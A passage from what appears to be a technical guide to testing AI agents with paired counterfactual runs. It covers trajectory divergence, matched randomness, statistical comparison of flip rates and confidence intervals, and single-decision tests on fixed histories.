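and the approximation becomes exact in the limit as $d_0$ shrinks to zero and $t$ then grows without bound.

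A growth factor of 1.1 per step corresponds to an exponent of about 0.095. Young and Pugeault trained agents with three algorithms (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3) on seven simulated control tasks, shifted the starting states by $10^{-4}$ units and tracked the gaps between the original and shifted runs for 1,000 steps. The policies and environments were deterministic, so the shift was the only difference between the runs.

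On three simple tasks, such as balancing a pole, SAC and TD3 produced negative exponents, so nearby runs converged. On the four tasks with a walking or running body, all three algorithms produced positive exponents. The gaps between runs grew exponentially but stayed within a limited region, which is characteristic of chaos. A controller that did nothing had an exponent of zero on every task, so the trained policies caused the growth. In one example, Young and Pugeault changed the angle of a walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees. The runs had clearly separated after 50 steps, and their total rewards varied considerably.

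An invariance test that compares the walker's exact position late in a run would therefore fail almost any such agent, whatever the edit was. Making the starting states more alike helps little. If the gap grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, one millimetre can become one metre in about 72 steps, and starting with a gap ten times smaller delays this by only about 24 steps.

Rewards can be more stable than states. On the simple tasks, Dreamer V3 moved in a mildly chaotic way, but its rewards converged because it kept circling within a high-reward region. A tester who compared only returns would pass the agent even though its positions diverged. Chaos also depends partly on training. When Young and Pugeault added a penalty on the exponent to Dreamer V3's training objective, the resulting policies were less chaotic.

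### A web agent after one forced change

Language-model agents choose between discrete actions, and a single choice can take them to a different page. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a web agent's runs diverge. The agent, built on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, worked on live websites. At each step it had to choose from a list of available actions, such as clicking a certain link. Sometimes it picked an element that was not on the list, and Aghzal and colleagues wanted to find out why.

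They hoped to build pairs of runs in which the agent chose a real element in one and an invented element in the other. To do so, they took steps at which the agent had made a valid choice, removed that choice from the list and ran the agent again. It invented an element in only 38% of cases. They then followed both runs for three more steps:

| Steps after the removal | Pairs choosing the same element | Overlap of page text |
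|---|---|---|
| 0 | none possible | 1.000 |
| 1 | 28.1% | 0.521 |
| 2 | 22.2% | 0.634 |
| 3 | 27.3% | 0.672 |

The overlap is the number of distinct words that appear on both pages, divided by the number that appear on either. One step after the removal, the overlap between the two runs' pages was about half, and the runs chose the same element in just over a quarter of pairs.

The first divergence was forced, since the agent couldn't repeat a choice that was no longer on the list. These numbers therefore describe how runs separate after an action changes, and can't be used to estimate $e$, the chance that a harmless edit changes an action. The websites were also live, so some of the difference may come from pages that changed between visits.

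Aghzal and colleagues concluded that the two runs were no longer comparable after a single step. That is right for their purpose of copying the model's internal activations from one run into the other, but too strict for many behavioural tests. Two runs on different pages can still both end with the right car in the search results, and a tester can compare that. The overlap rose again after falling to 0.521, possibly because some runs returned to similar pages, although pages from one site also share menus and other text.

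### Matched randomness

Many environments and agents involve chance. If a pedestrian steps into the road in one run but not in the other, the tester can't tell whether the car braked because of the edit. *Matched randomness* solves this by giving both runs the same random events.

To do this, the tester first has to separate chance from everything else. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, write the simulator and the agent as four functions that involve no hidden chance:

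$$w_t = W(w_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \omega), \qquad o_t = O(w_t, \omega),$$
$$m_t = M(m_{t-1}, o_t, \omega), \qquad a_t = A(m_t, \omega).$$

Here $w_t$ is the state of the world, $o_t$ the observation, $m_t$ the agent's memory and $a_t$ its action. All randomness, including the agent's own, comes from the random seed $\omega$, so a run with the same starting point and the same $\omega$ repeats exactly. The tester can therefore rewind a run to any step, change one thing and let it continue as a new branch. The original run and the new branch share everything up to the edit and use the same $\omega$ afterwards.

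#### Saving and restoring

Rewinding requires a complete copy of the situation. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, a paper on agents that repair software, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call a test environment *forkable* over $h$ steps if any fixed sequence of $h$ actions has the same distribution of results from the restored state as from the original. A repair agent's state includes the project files, the fault description, the conversation so far and every tool's output. Leaving out any of these, or a background process or a clock, introduces a second, unintended edit. A simple check is to restore the state, edit nothing and see whether the run repeats.

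Real software often fails that check. Li, Wang and colleagues ran candidate tasks three times and kept 3,472 that behaved consistently. Live websites are even harder because a tester can save the agent's state but not the server's.

Li, Wang and colleagues use their own branches in training, to estimate how much a particular action contributed to success. They restore the state before that action, have the agent take a different one, and let it continue with freshly sampled choices, so the branch is not fully matched to the original run. If the original run repairs the fault and the branch does not, the changed action may be the reason, or the agent may have been unlucky later. They prove that this luck averages out for a fixed step, which is enough for training on thousands of runs but not for judging a single pair.

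#### Attaching noise to events

Giving both runs the same seed is not sufficient, because of how most programs use seeds. A seed starts a fixed sequence of numbers, and the program takes the next one whenever it needs a random decision. Suppose that the corridor floor is slippery, so that the simulator uses one number per move to decide whether the agent slips. It uses an additional number when the agent reaches the key, to decide whether it drops it. With the door locked, the agent reaches the key on its second move:

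| Number in the sequence | Door locked | Door unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| first | slip on move 1? | slip on move 1? |
| second | slip on move 2? | slip on move 2? |
| third | key dropped? | slip on move 3? |
| fourth | slip on move 3? | next random decision, if any |

From the third random number on, the two runs use the same numbers for different purposes. As a result, the agent may slip on its third move in one run and not in the other, even though both runs had the same seed.

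The remedy is to attach each random number to an event instead of to a place in the sequence. The simulator computes the number from the seed, the name of the event and the time, for example from "seed 7, slip, move 3". Both runs then get the same number for that event, however many other random decisions came before it. The equations of Déletang and colleagues allow this but don't require it, because they don't specify which part of $\omega$ each event uses.

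The rule that determines when an event happens affects what the test measures. In a driving simulator, a pedestrian could step out 12 seconds into the run, or when the car is 20 metres away. If an edit makes the car slower, the pedestrian still steps out at 12 seconds under the first rule, but the car may be too far away to have to brake. The second rule keeps the encounter the same but changes when it happens. The second rule is probably better for testing how the car handles pedestrians, while the first is better for testing how it fares in a given stretch of traffic.

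The agent's own choices need the same treatment. A policy might move left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4, both before and after an edit. If the two runs draw their actions independently, the actions differ in 48% of pairs even though the edit had no effect. If the edit changes the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.5, they differ in 50% of pairs, which is very hard to distinguish from 48%. Instead, both runs can share one random number between 0 and 1, with the agent moving left if the number is below its probability of moving left. The actions then never differ if the probabilities are unchanged. If the probability of moving left drops from 0.6 to 0.5, they differ in the 10% of pairs where the number falls between those values.

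Li, Zheng and colleagues assume that the agent is deterministic and that all randomness comes from fixed noise in the environment, so that internal randomness can't be mistaken for a fault in the policy. When a language model runs on someone else's server, the tester often can't control the random numbers. The tester can instead repeat both runs many times, including repeats without an edit.

#### What stays matched after the runs diverge

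Events that the agent can't influence, such as rain or the arrival of a delivery, happen at the same time in both runs. Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2021), in *Did I Do That?*, separate such events from the effects of an agent's actions by comparing what happened with what would happen on average across all the available actions. In one of their examples, an agent loses health when a bomb explodes nearby. The bomb would have exploded whatever the agent did, but the agent could have avoided the damage by moving away. In a matched pair, the bomb explodes in both runs, and any difference in health comes from where the agent was standing.

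The agent's position, observations and memory no longer match between the two runs, nor does the behaviour of anyone who reacts to it. Even the same random event may have different consequences. If the agent slips on move 5 in both runs, it may lose a move in one run and fall into a pit in the other.

Matched randomness therefore lets the tester attribute the total difference between two runs to the edit, for that particular sequence of random events. A difference at step 20 still may not reflect how the agent used the edited feature at that step, because the agent may be reacting sensibly to a situation that its first different action created. To isolate a later decision, the tester has to restore a common state and make the edit there.

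### Where in the run to make the edit

The simplest place to make an edit is the initial state. Li, Zheng and colleagues edit only that state, because the environment and the agent then produce all the later states normally. Changing a later state by hand might create a situation that could never arise. An edit at the start shows how the agent behaves when the feature has been different all along. But if the runs diverge early, the agent may never reach the situation the tester cares about.

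The tester can instead stop the run partway and change the world, leaving the agent's memory as it is. The agent then remembers one world but observes another, so the test shows which it relies on. Déletang and colleagues did this when they pushed agents across a corridor to see whether the agents remembered a cue or just followed the nearest wall.

A tester can also change a feature of the world partway through a run and rewrite the agent's history so that it shows the edited feature from the beginning. This test shows what the agent would do next from that same position if the feature had always been different.

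The corridor shows how these tests can disagree. Suppose that the door-reader checks the lock at every step, and add a new policy, the note-taker, which checks it once at the start and relies on its memory afterwards. The door starts out locked. In the mid-run tests, the tester unlocks it after the agent has taken one step towards the key. The table gives the total number of moves:

| Policy | Unlocked at the start | Unlocked after one move, memory kept | Unlocked after one move, history rewritten |
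|---|---|---|---|
| Door-reader | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Note-taker | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Key-fetcher | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Only the test that keeps the memory distinguishes the note-taker from the door-reader. Whether the note-taker's 7 moves are a fault depends on the environment. If doors never change during a run, its memory would always be correct without the tester's change, which created a state that cannot occur under the rules. If someone else might unlock the door, the note-taker should have looked again.

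Aghzal and colleagues found a case in which an agent's memory hid an edit. They disrupted the web agent's list of available actions by adding noise to the model's internal representation of it. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element earlier and could recover it from the record of its past actions. The disruption changed the agent's decision only when the list was its sole source for the element. A tester who edited the list but left the history alone might wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't read the list, because the history contained the same information.

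To rewrite the history of a language-model agent, the tester has to change every mention of the feature, including those in the agent's own remarks, such as a note that it is fetching the key because the door is locked. If the agent is a network whose memory is a list of numbers rather than text, the tester has to feed it the edited observations from the beginning while forcing it to repeat its original actions, so that the function $M$ builds a new memory.

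The rewritten history may still contain a move that the agent would never have made. An agent that had seen an open door from the start would not have stepped left. A language model may treat that step as evidence that there was a reason to go left, and keep going left. One way to limit this problem is to rewrite only histories in which every action would also have been reasonable in the edited world. For an agent without memory, the history doesn't matter, so both mid-run tests give the same result.

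### How long to run the pair

The shortest test compares a single decision. The tester restores a state, makes the edit and looks only at the next action. The two runs have no time to diverge, so if the randomness is matched, the edit must have caused any difference. This is the best way to find out whether the agent reads a feature when it matters. It can't show whether a wrong action does any harm, or whether the agent would correct it one step later. It also misses features that only matter later, such as a taxi's destination before the passenger is on board.

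A full run includes all of this, and only a full run shows how the edit affects the final outcome. But that outcome is hard to trace back to a decision, and it can hide differences between the two runs. In the software-repair tasks of Li, Wang and colleagues, a run of up to 50 actions scores 1 if the final repair passes a set of hidden tests and 0 otherwise. An agent could react to an irrelevant edit at ten different steps and still score 1 in both runs.

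A short branch is a compromise in which the tester restores a state, makes the edit and lets the agent continue for a few steps. With $e = 0.02$, the runs still match after five steps in 90% of pairs, compared with 36% after 50, and a growth factor of 1.1 enlarges a gap by only 61% over those five steps. The agent has time to correct a slip or to reach the point where the edit matters. Since the branch usually stops before the task is finished, the tester needs something else to judge, such as whether the agent has picked up the key or how many more moves the best plan would need from there.

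How long a branch should run depends on the edit. A branch that tests the taxi's destination has to continue past the pick-up, but the tester can shorten it by restoring a state just before the pick-up. In chaotic tasks such as walking, the branch should end before tiny differences grow large enough to hide the edit's effect, unless the tester compares something more stable than exact positions.

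Testing an edit at every step of a 50-step run requires the agent to make 50 new decisions if the tester looks only at the next action, 240 if each branch runs for up to five steps, and 1,275 if every branch continues to the end. Li, Wang and colleagues ran branches to the end but limited themselves to four per run. Even so, training took 321 hours of processor time on H100 chips, compared with 188 for the same number of original runs without branches. They branched at steps where the agent was uncertain and favored actions that change something, giving the most weight to editing a file and the least to reading one. A tester could use a similar rule to find decisions that are likely to flip, but should also include steps where the agent is confident and the edit is strongly relevant, because an agent that ignores the feature may be confident and wrong there.

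## Measuring the difference between paired runs

After both runs of a pair end, the tester can compare their action sequences, end states and returns. No single number covers all three, and most of the usual measures can give a bad agent a perfect score.

### Reacting to the right edits

The *response rate* is the share of relevant edits after which the agent's next action changes, and *stability* is the share of irrelevant edits after which it stays the same. An agent that never changes its action has 100% stability and a 0% response rate, while one that always changes its action has the opposite scores. A tester who reports only one number will therefore give one of these agents a perfect score, and a tester who averages the two will give both agents 50%.

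More generally, if an agent changes its action with the same probability $c$ after every edit, its response rate is $c$ and its stability is $1-c$. The two always add up to 1, so only a sum above 1 is evidence that the agent reacts more to relevant edits than to irrelevant ones. In the corridor, starting from a locked door and a grey wall, the policies score as follows on their first move:

| Policy | Response to unlocking | Stability under repainting | Passes both |
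|---|---|---|---|
| Door-reader | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Key-fetcher | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Wall-reader | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always changes | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last column is the share of base states (the unedited starting points) at which the agent passes both tests. This share depends on how often the agent fails both tests at the same base state, as well as on the two separate rates. An agent with a response rate and a stability of 80% each can pass both tests at anywhere from 60% to 80% of base states. The share is the counterpart of contrast consistency, and it drops as the number of tests per base state grows. An agent that passes each test 95% of the time passes all of ten independent tests only about 60% of the time, so shares are comparable only when they are based on the same number of tests.

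The response rate also counts any change in behavior as a success, even a wrong one, such as standing still when the door is unlocked. If the tester knows the optimal actions, a better test is to require one in both situations, which also allows for ties between optimal actions.

### Where runs separate and whether they rejoin

The divergence step shows how long two runs stayed together, but its average is misleading when some pairs never diverge. Suppose that out of ten pairs of 50-step runs, four diverge, at steps 5, 10, 15 and 20. The average over those four is 12.5, although most pairs stayed together to the end. *Survival analysis*, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive when a study ends, counts the other six as pairs that lasted at least 50 steps. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to 84,540 runs in which language-model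 agents could wait or claim a reward early.

How early two runs diverge doesn't determine how serious the divergence is. To judge that, the tester can check for *recovery*, meaning that the runs return to equivalent states. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts the effects of an edit into three kinds: local effects stay within the turn where they first appear, recovered effects spread to later turns and then disappear, and persistent effects are still there at the end. In its tests of scientific agents, only 17.1% of the effects that spread to later turns eventually disappeared.

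Comparing two runs step by step can miss that they differ for a while and then reach the same state. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) gives the example of one run that books a hotel and then a flight, and another that books the flight first. The actions contradict each other at both steps, but the runs end with the same confirmation. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) aligns the runs of web agents wherever they visit the same state, even if they reach it at different steps. A tester can then see that an agent took a two-step detour and rejoined the original path.

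*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the distance between action sequences in two ways. The first distance depends only on how often each type of action occurs. The second is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. In the two-row corridor, an agent can start with down, left, left or with left, down, left before its five moves to the right. The action frequencies are identical, so the first distance is zero, while the second is 2/8, or 0.25.

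Comparing only the end states avoids the problem of step order, but the tester has to decide which parts of the end state count. For example, two otherwise identical bookings will have different confirmation numbers. Equal end states also don't show that either one is correct, or that the agent took no wasteful steps.

### Extra cost and return

A measure of waste needs a standard, because a good agent's costs should change when the task gets easier, as the door-reader's do when the tester unlocks the door. Let $C^*(s)$ be the number of moves in the shortest plan from state $s$. The *extra cost* of a move from $s$ to $s'$ is

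$$1 + C^*(s') - C^*(s),$$

which is zero if the move belongs to a shortest plan. When the door is open, each of the key-fetcher's two steps to the left has an extra cost of 2, and its other moves cost nothing extra. Over a whole run, the intermediate terms cancel and the total is the length of the run minus the length of the best plan, here $7 - 3 = 4$. The key-fetcher's extra cost therefore rises from 0 to 4 after the edit, while the door-reader's is 0 both times. In environments with chance, the equivalent is $\max_b Q^*(s,b) - Q^*(s,a)$, the expected return that the agent gives up by taking action $a$.

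Extra cost shows which moves were wasteful, but to measure it the tester must compute the best remaining plan. For language-model agents, a cruder substitute is the number of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) that the model processes. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) found that one model's successful runs took 73% more tokens on average after edits, although the median hardly changed. A few very long runs caused the increase, and a success rate would not have shown it. However, the successful runs with and without edits may come from different tasks. Comparing token counts only in pairs where both runs succeed removes that difference.

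The change in average return is the easiest measure to compute, and it covers everything the designer chose to reward. But it misses detours that the reward doesn't penalize, and it hides losses on some tasks when gains on others offset them.

### A worked example with 200 pairs

Suppose that a tester runs an agent on 200 different tasks, once with and once without an irrelevant edit. The agent succeeds in 160 unedited runs and 145 edited runs:

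| | Edited run succeeds | Edited run fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited run succeeds | 136 | 24 | 160 |
| Unedited run fails | 9 | 31 | 40 |
| Total | 145 | 55 | 200 |

The success rate falls from 80% to 72.5%, a net change of 7.5 points. The flip rate is $(24+9)/200 = 16.5\%$, more than twice as large, because the 9 gains cancel 9 of the losses in the net change.

Neither number can replace the other. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to rewording as the success rate after rewording divided by the original success rate, capped at 1. Here the ratio is $145/160 = 0.91$. It would be the same whether 15 tasks had gone from success to failure and none the other way, or 55 had gone from success to failure and 40 the other way, but the flip rate would be 7.5% in the first case and 47.5% in the second. Because of the cap, an edit that raises the success rate also gets the same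 ratio, 1, as an edit that has no effect.

To test whether the net change could be luck, the tester can use *McNemar's test*, which looks only at the pairs that flipped. If the edit makes no difference to the agent's chances of success, a flip is equally likely in either direction. With $b = 24$ losses and $c = 9$ gains, the test statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{15^2}{33} \approx 6.8.$$

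Luck alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value this large about 0.9% of the time. The 0.9% is an approximation. The exact version of the test computes the probability that 33 tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as 24 to 9, which is about 1.4%. The exact version is safer when few pairs flip. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn against the usual approximations on test sets with fewer than a few hundred items.

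The tester should also report how precisely the data determine the 7.5 points. Let $d_i$ be the change in task $i$: $-1$ for a loss, $+1$ for a gain and 0 otherwise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the average change as

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(d)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.165 - 0.075^2}{200}} \approx 2.8 \text{ points}.$$

A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so the drop is probably between 2 and 13 points. If the tester had only the two success rates and ignored which runs belonged together, the standard error would be

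$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.725 \times 0.275}{200}} \approx 4.2 \text{ points}.$$

The interval would then run from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of 16, so the tester could not rule out that the edit had no effect.

Pairing helps because tasks differ in difficulty. The agent succeeded both times on 136 tasks and failed both times on 31. The unpaired formula includes the chance that the unedited runs got easier tasks, which can't happen here because both sets of runs used the same tasks. Without pairing, the tester would need about 450 runs of each kind to get a standard error of 2.8 points.

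Even with pairing, a small sample can leave a difference undetected. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports acceptance rates of 9.5%, 9.5% and 21.4% for three research agents, but McNemar's test detected no difference between any two of them on the 70 prompts graded for all three.

### Agents that disagree with themselves

Many agents act differently when they run the same task twice. If an agent solves a task 80% of the time, two independent runs disagree with probability

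$$2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32\%,$$

even when the tester changes nothing. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of such a task as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the success rate. This gives 1 for a task the agent always or never solves, 0 for one it solves half the time, and 0.36 in this case.

A flip rate therefore needs a control in which the tester runs the unedited task twice and counts how often the results differ. Only flips beyond that rate are evidence of an effect. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, fed a language model's output back to it for 30 steps and inserted text partway through. Up to about 67% of the runs ended in a different group of texts from the matching unedited runs. But two unedited runs ended in different groups about 35% of the time, so the inserted text accounted for at most about 32 percentage points.

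The subtraction can go wrong if the edit also changes how random the outcome is. Suppose the edit raises the success rate from 80% to 90%. An edited and an unedited run then disagree 26% of the time, less than the 32% for two unedited runs, so the effect appears to be negative. The tester can fix this by repeating the edited task as well. If the success rates are $p$ without the edit and $q$ with it, and all runs are independent, then

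$$\underbrace{p(1-q) + q(1-p)}_{\text{edited against unedited}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\underbrace{2p(1-p)}_{\text{unedited repeats}} + \underbrace{2q(1-q)}_{\text{edited repeats}}\big] = (p-q)^2.$$

For success rates of 80% and 90%, the corrected flip rate is $26\% - 25\% = 1\%$. Because the difference is squared, a ten-point effect adds only one point to the flip rate and is easy to miss. If the two runs share their random numbers in the right way, all ten points show up as flips. Squaring also keeps opposite effects from canceling. If an edit makes half the tasks 30 points easier and the other half 30 points harder, the average score doesn't change, but the corrected flip rate is 9%.

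Harmless edits can change which tasks a model gets right while barely changing its overall accuracy. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested tool calling, in which a model must answer a request by naming the right function or functions and filling in the arguments. A Gemini model scored 80.7% when extra spaces were removed from the request and 81.7% when the request was wrapped in neutral labels. The reported variance implies that about 4% of the results differed between these two versions, compared with roughly 1% between repeats of the same prompt.

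McNemar's test doesn't need this correction. Random flips are equally likely in both directions, so they make a real effect harder to see but don't create a false one. In the worked example, 24 losses against 9 gains are evidence of harm even if most of the 33 flips were random.

The divergence step needs a control. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that unedited runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their tokens. In one pair, the runs first differed when the agent planned to "search for" a piece of code in one and to "check" the source code in the other. The first run failed and the second succeeded.

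Lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how much chance enters its choice of words, reduces the randomness, but Miller advises against it because it also changes the behaviour under study. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero. Its runs still differed at zero, although the median position of the first different token moved from 5 to 56.

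Averaging over repeated runs reduces the noise without changing the agent. Miller calculates that if the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, running each task $K$ times multiplies the variance of the average score by $(1+2/K)/3$, compared with running it once. Four runs halve the variance, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the random choice of tasks also contributes to it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons of models, repeated runs usually vary more than the choice of questions does, so repeats are often worthwhile. On a test with 164 programming questions, pairing and averaging reduced the smallest difference that Wang could detect from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

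### Pairs from the same base state

The calculations for the 200 pairs assume that each pair comes from a separate task. If the pairs came from 20 base states with ten edits each, the results within each group would probably be similar, and the data would contain less information than 200 independent pairs. The problem is worse if the tester compares all ten edited runs with a single unedited run, because one lucky success then affects ten pairs. Xu and colleagues used this design with 25 tasks per benchmark, 12 edits per task and one run of each version, so the 300 edited runs on each benchmark shared 25 unedited ones.

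Miller's solution is to add up the deviations within each group before squaring them. If $c$ runs over the groups,

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c}(d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

When changes within a group are correlated, their deviations tend to go in the same direction and average out less, so the standard error is larger. If the changes within each group of ten had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error in the example would grow by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 9 \times 0.3} \approx 1.9$, from 2.8 to 5.4 points, and the 7.5-point drop would no longer be distinguishable from zero. Miller found that accounting for clustering made the standard error about three times as large on a reading test with many questions per passage.

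The tester can also resample the data to see how much the result varies, as long as each group stays together. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does this. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, likewise treats its 60 scenarios, not its 180 paired runs, as the units of analysis.

### Many edits and their combinations

Testing many edits produces false alarms. If none of 30 edits has any effect and the tester accepts a 5% risk of error for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79% when the tests are independent. *Holm's procedure* limits the overall risk to 5%. It uses each result's p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the edit has no effect. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be at most 0.05/30, the next at most 0.05/29, and so on until one fails. That result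 and all those with larger p-values count as inconclusive. In *Decision-Centric Research* (2026), 28 of 30 comparisons between two models had p-values below 0.05, and 26 remained significant after the correction. The drop in the worked example has an exact p-value of 0.014, which would not pass even if it were the smallest of 30. The correction has to cover every edit the tester tried, including those left out of the report.

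To compare the effects of different edits, the tester also has to control which tasks get which edit. If rewordings go mainly to easy tasks and tool changes to hard ones, a difference between their measured effects may come from the tasks. The tester can apply every edit to every task or, if that is too expensive, assign the edits at random. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) randomizes the positions, labels, prices and ratings of eight products in a mock shop and estimates the effect of each feature from the same set of runs. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) shows shopping agents two products and tests each nudge on the first product, on the second and on neither, so that a tester can separate the effect of the nudge from a preference for one of the products.

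Testing edits one at a time can't show how they act together. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of the original tasks, 78% after a rewording, 75% after the tester renames a tool, and 50% after both changes. Adding the separate losses of 2 and 5 points predicts 73%, so the combination does 23 points more damage than expected. This difference is the *interaction*:

$$I = Y_{\text{both}} - (Y_{\text{base}} + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2),$$

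where $Y$ is a success rate and each $\Delta$ is the change caused by one edit alone. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the same formula with three factors. With three, however, the result mixes interactions between two factors with any that require all three.

Whether two edits appear to interact also depends on the scale. If each edit independently halves an 80% success rate, the formula predicts a combined rate of zero, but the actual rate is 20%. This looks like a positive interaction only because the formula adds losses that multiply. For tool-using agents, *ToolRobustBench* (2026) found that success under two kinds of edit together was generally lower than under either kind alone, and that the worse of the two separate scores poorly predicted the combined score.

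A *full factorial design* tests every combination. With ten edits that are each either present or absent, this takes 1,024 versions of every task. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tests only 8 of the 16 combinations of four components. It chooses the eight so that interactions between two components don't distort the estimate of any single component's effect, but some of these interactions can't be distinguished from each other.

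A tester who only wants to find failures may need far fewer combinations. A *covering array* is a set of tests in which every combination of settings for any two factors appears at least once. Six versions of a task are enough to form a covering array for ten edits. *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016) cites research on real software indicating that testing all two-way combinations would detect 70% of faults, and all three-way combinations 90%. These percentages may not hold for trained agents, whose failures may depend on many features at once. If one of the six versions fails, the tester still has to remove edits one by one to find which combination caused the failure.

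## Testing one decision at a time on a fixed history

The surest way to keep two runs from diverging is to end both after one decision. The tester shows the agent a record of past steps, called a *fixed history*, and asks only for the next action, then edits the last observation and asks again. Nobody carries out the agent's answers, so the test doesn't need a working environment, and a recording from a live website stays usable after the site changes.

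Li, Krishnan and Padman tested seventeen fast systems this way. Fourteen were decision models, which choose among supplied options without writing any text. The other three were ordinary language models, scored by the probability they gave each option. GPT-6.1, which reasons before it answers, served as a reference. Decision models leave no written reasoning to inspect, so when one errs, its choices are the only evidence of what went wrong.

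The benchmark has 65,228 records, but more than half are reading exercises that Li, Krishnan and Padman did not analyse. Their main results come from 19,663 situations in settings such as simulated households, grid worlds, cooking games, customer service and coding. Each record contains a goal, the earlier actions and observations, any rules that apply, and a list of every available action. In the simulators, they drew a map from what the history revealed, found all the shortest plans on it, and accepted the first action of any of those plans as correct.

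*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) likewise judges an agent only by what it could know, in a stock-keeping task that lasts 26 simulated weeks. The reference policy calculates the probabilities of the hidden conditions from exactly the observations that the agent receives. If the reference policy could see those conditions directly, a score below the reference wouldn't show whether the agent didn't know something or knew it and didn't act.

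### What happened after the edits

Li, Krishnan and Padman built matched triples, each consisting of an original situation, a version with a relevant edit and a version with an irrelevant one. In the household simulator, a relevant edit might change the shelf where a needed object was seen, so that the agent should go somewhere else. Cygnet, Clef and Gemma changed their action after 91–96% of relevant edits, Qwen3.8-27B after 79% and JEV after 71%. These five systems kept their action after 89–97% of irrelevant edits, while OpenAI Decisions did so after 80%.

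Some of these changes may be noise. When Li, Krishnan and Padman reran 2,783 of JEV's decisions five days later with the same situations, 3.7% of its choices were different.

The customer-service edits changed one field in a record so that company policy required a different tool call. For example, a different ticket class might mean that a passenger can no longer cancel. Systems that had reacted to most household edits often missed these:

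| System | Changed action after relevant household edit | Changed tool call after relevant policy edit |
|---|---|---|
| Clef | 91–96% | 22% |
| Torchcast-27B | 59% | 40% |
| OpenAI Decisions | 64% | 41% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79% | 57% |
| Eikos-27B | 84% | 72% |

The policy column comes from 83 triples, so a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 11 points either way. The difference between Clef and Eikos-27B is much larger.

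These systems had not overlooked the edited field. When Li, Krishnan and Padman also asked factual questions about the edited situations, OpenAI Decisions answered 99.5% correctly and every other system in the table answered all of them correctly. A tester who asked only about the facts would have concluded that the systems had taken the edit into account.

A low response rate can also have causes unrelated to the edit. Decider-chat-31B never chose the required tool call in these situations, so its failure to switch calls doesn't show whether it detected the change.

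Turk (2026), in *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, ran a similar test on the records of 224 cancer cases and wrote down the expected change in treatment before testing any model. For example, if a tumour's status for the protein HER2 changes from positive to negative, a model should stop recommending drugs that target HER2. When Turk changed whether the patient had already had surgery, the best of six models scored only 17.2% for adjusting its recommendations.

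Turk's study also shows how easily such edits go wrong. Medical professionals judged 37 of 100 sampled cases medically incoherent, including 29 of the 49 surgery cases. Some edits changed one section of a record while others still implied the old fact, and a model might reasonably treat the contradiction as a typing error. The results on surgery were still poor in the coherent cases. Turk excluded 73 of 153 attempts to delete test results because they changed nothing. Li, Krishnan and Padman found similar contradictions in some of their household edits, where a later visit to the same place conflicted with the edited sighting.

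### Misreading and misjudging

An agent that chooses wrongly may have misread the situation, or it may have read it correctly and misjudged what to do. Li, Krishnan and Padman separated these cases by pairing each decision with factual questions, such as where the agent is, what it is holding and whether its last action succeeded. The system answered each question separately, so neither the questions nor its answers could influence the decision. JEV's results were:

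| | Right action | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Every fact right | 66.0% | 17.3% |
| At least one fact wrong | 10.4% | 6.4% |

About 73% of JEV's wrong actions therefore came in situations where it had answered every factual question correctly. For the six most accurate systems, the share was between 73% and 85%.

Correct reading still matters. JEV chose wrongly in 21% of the situations where it got every fact right and in 38% of those where it got one wrong. Most of its errors follow correct reading partly because it reads correctly so often. As systems get better at reading, the share of errors that follow correct reading tends to rise, even if misreading is just as harmful when it happens.

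#### Whether the questions cover enough

A system may also answer every question correctly and still lack a fact the tester didn't ask about. In the corridor, suppose the tester asks where the agent is and whether it has the key, but not whether the door is locked. The correct answers are then the same whether or not the door is locked, although no first move is best in both cases. Li, Krishnan and Padman find such gaps by checking whether one action is right in every situation that has the same answers. If no such action exists, the tester can't blame a wrong choice on judgement alone.

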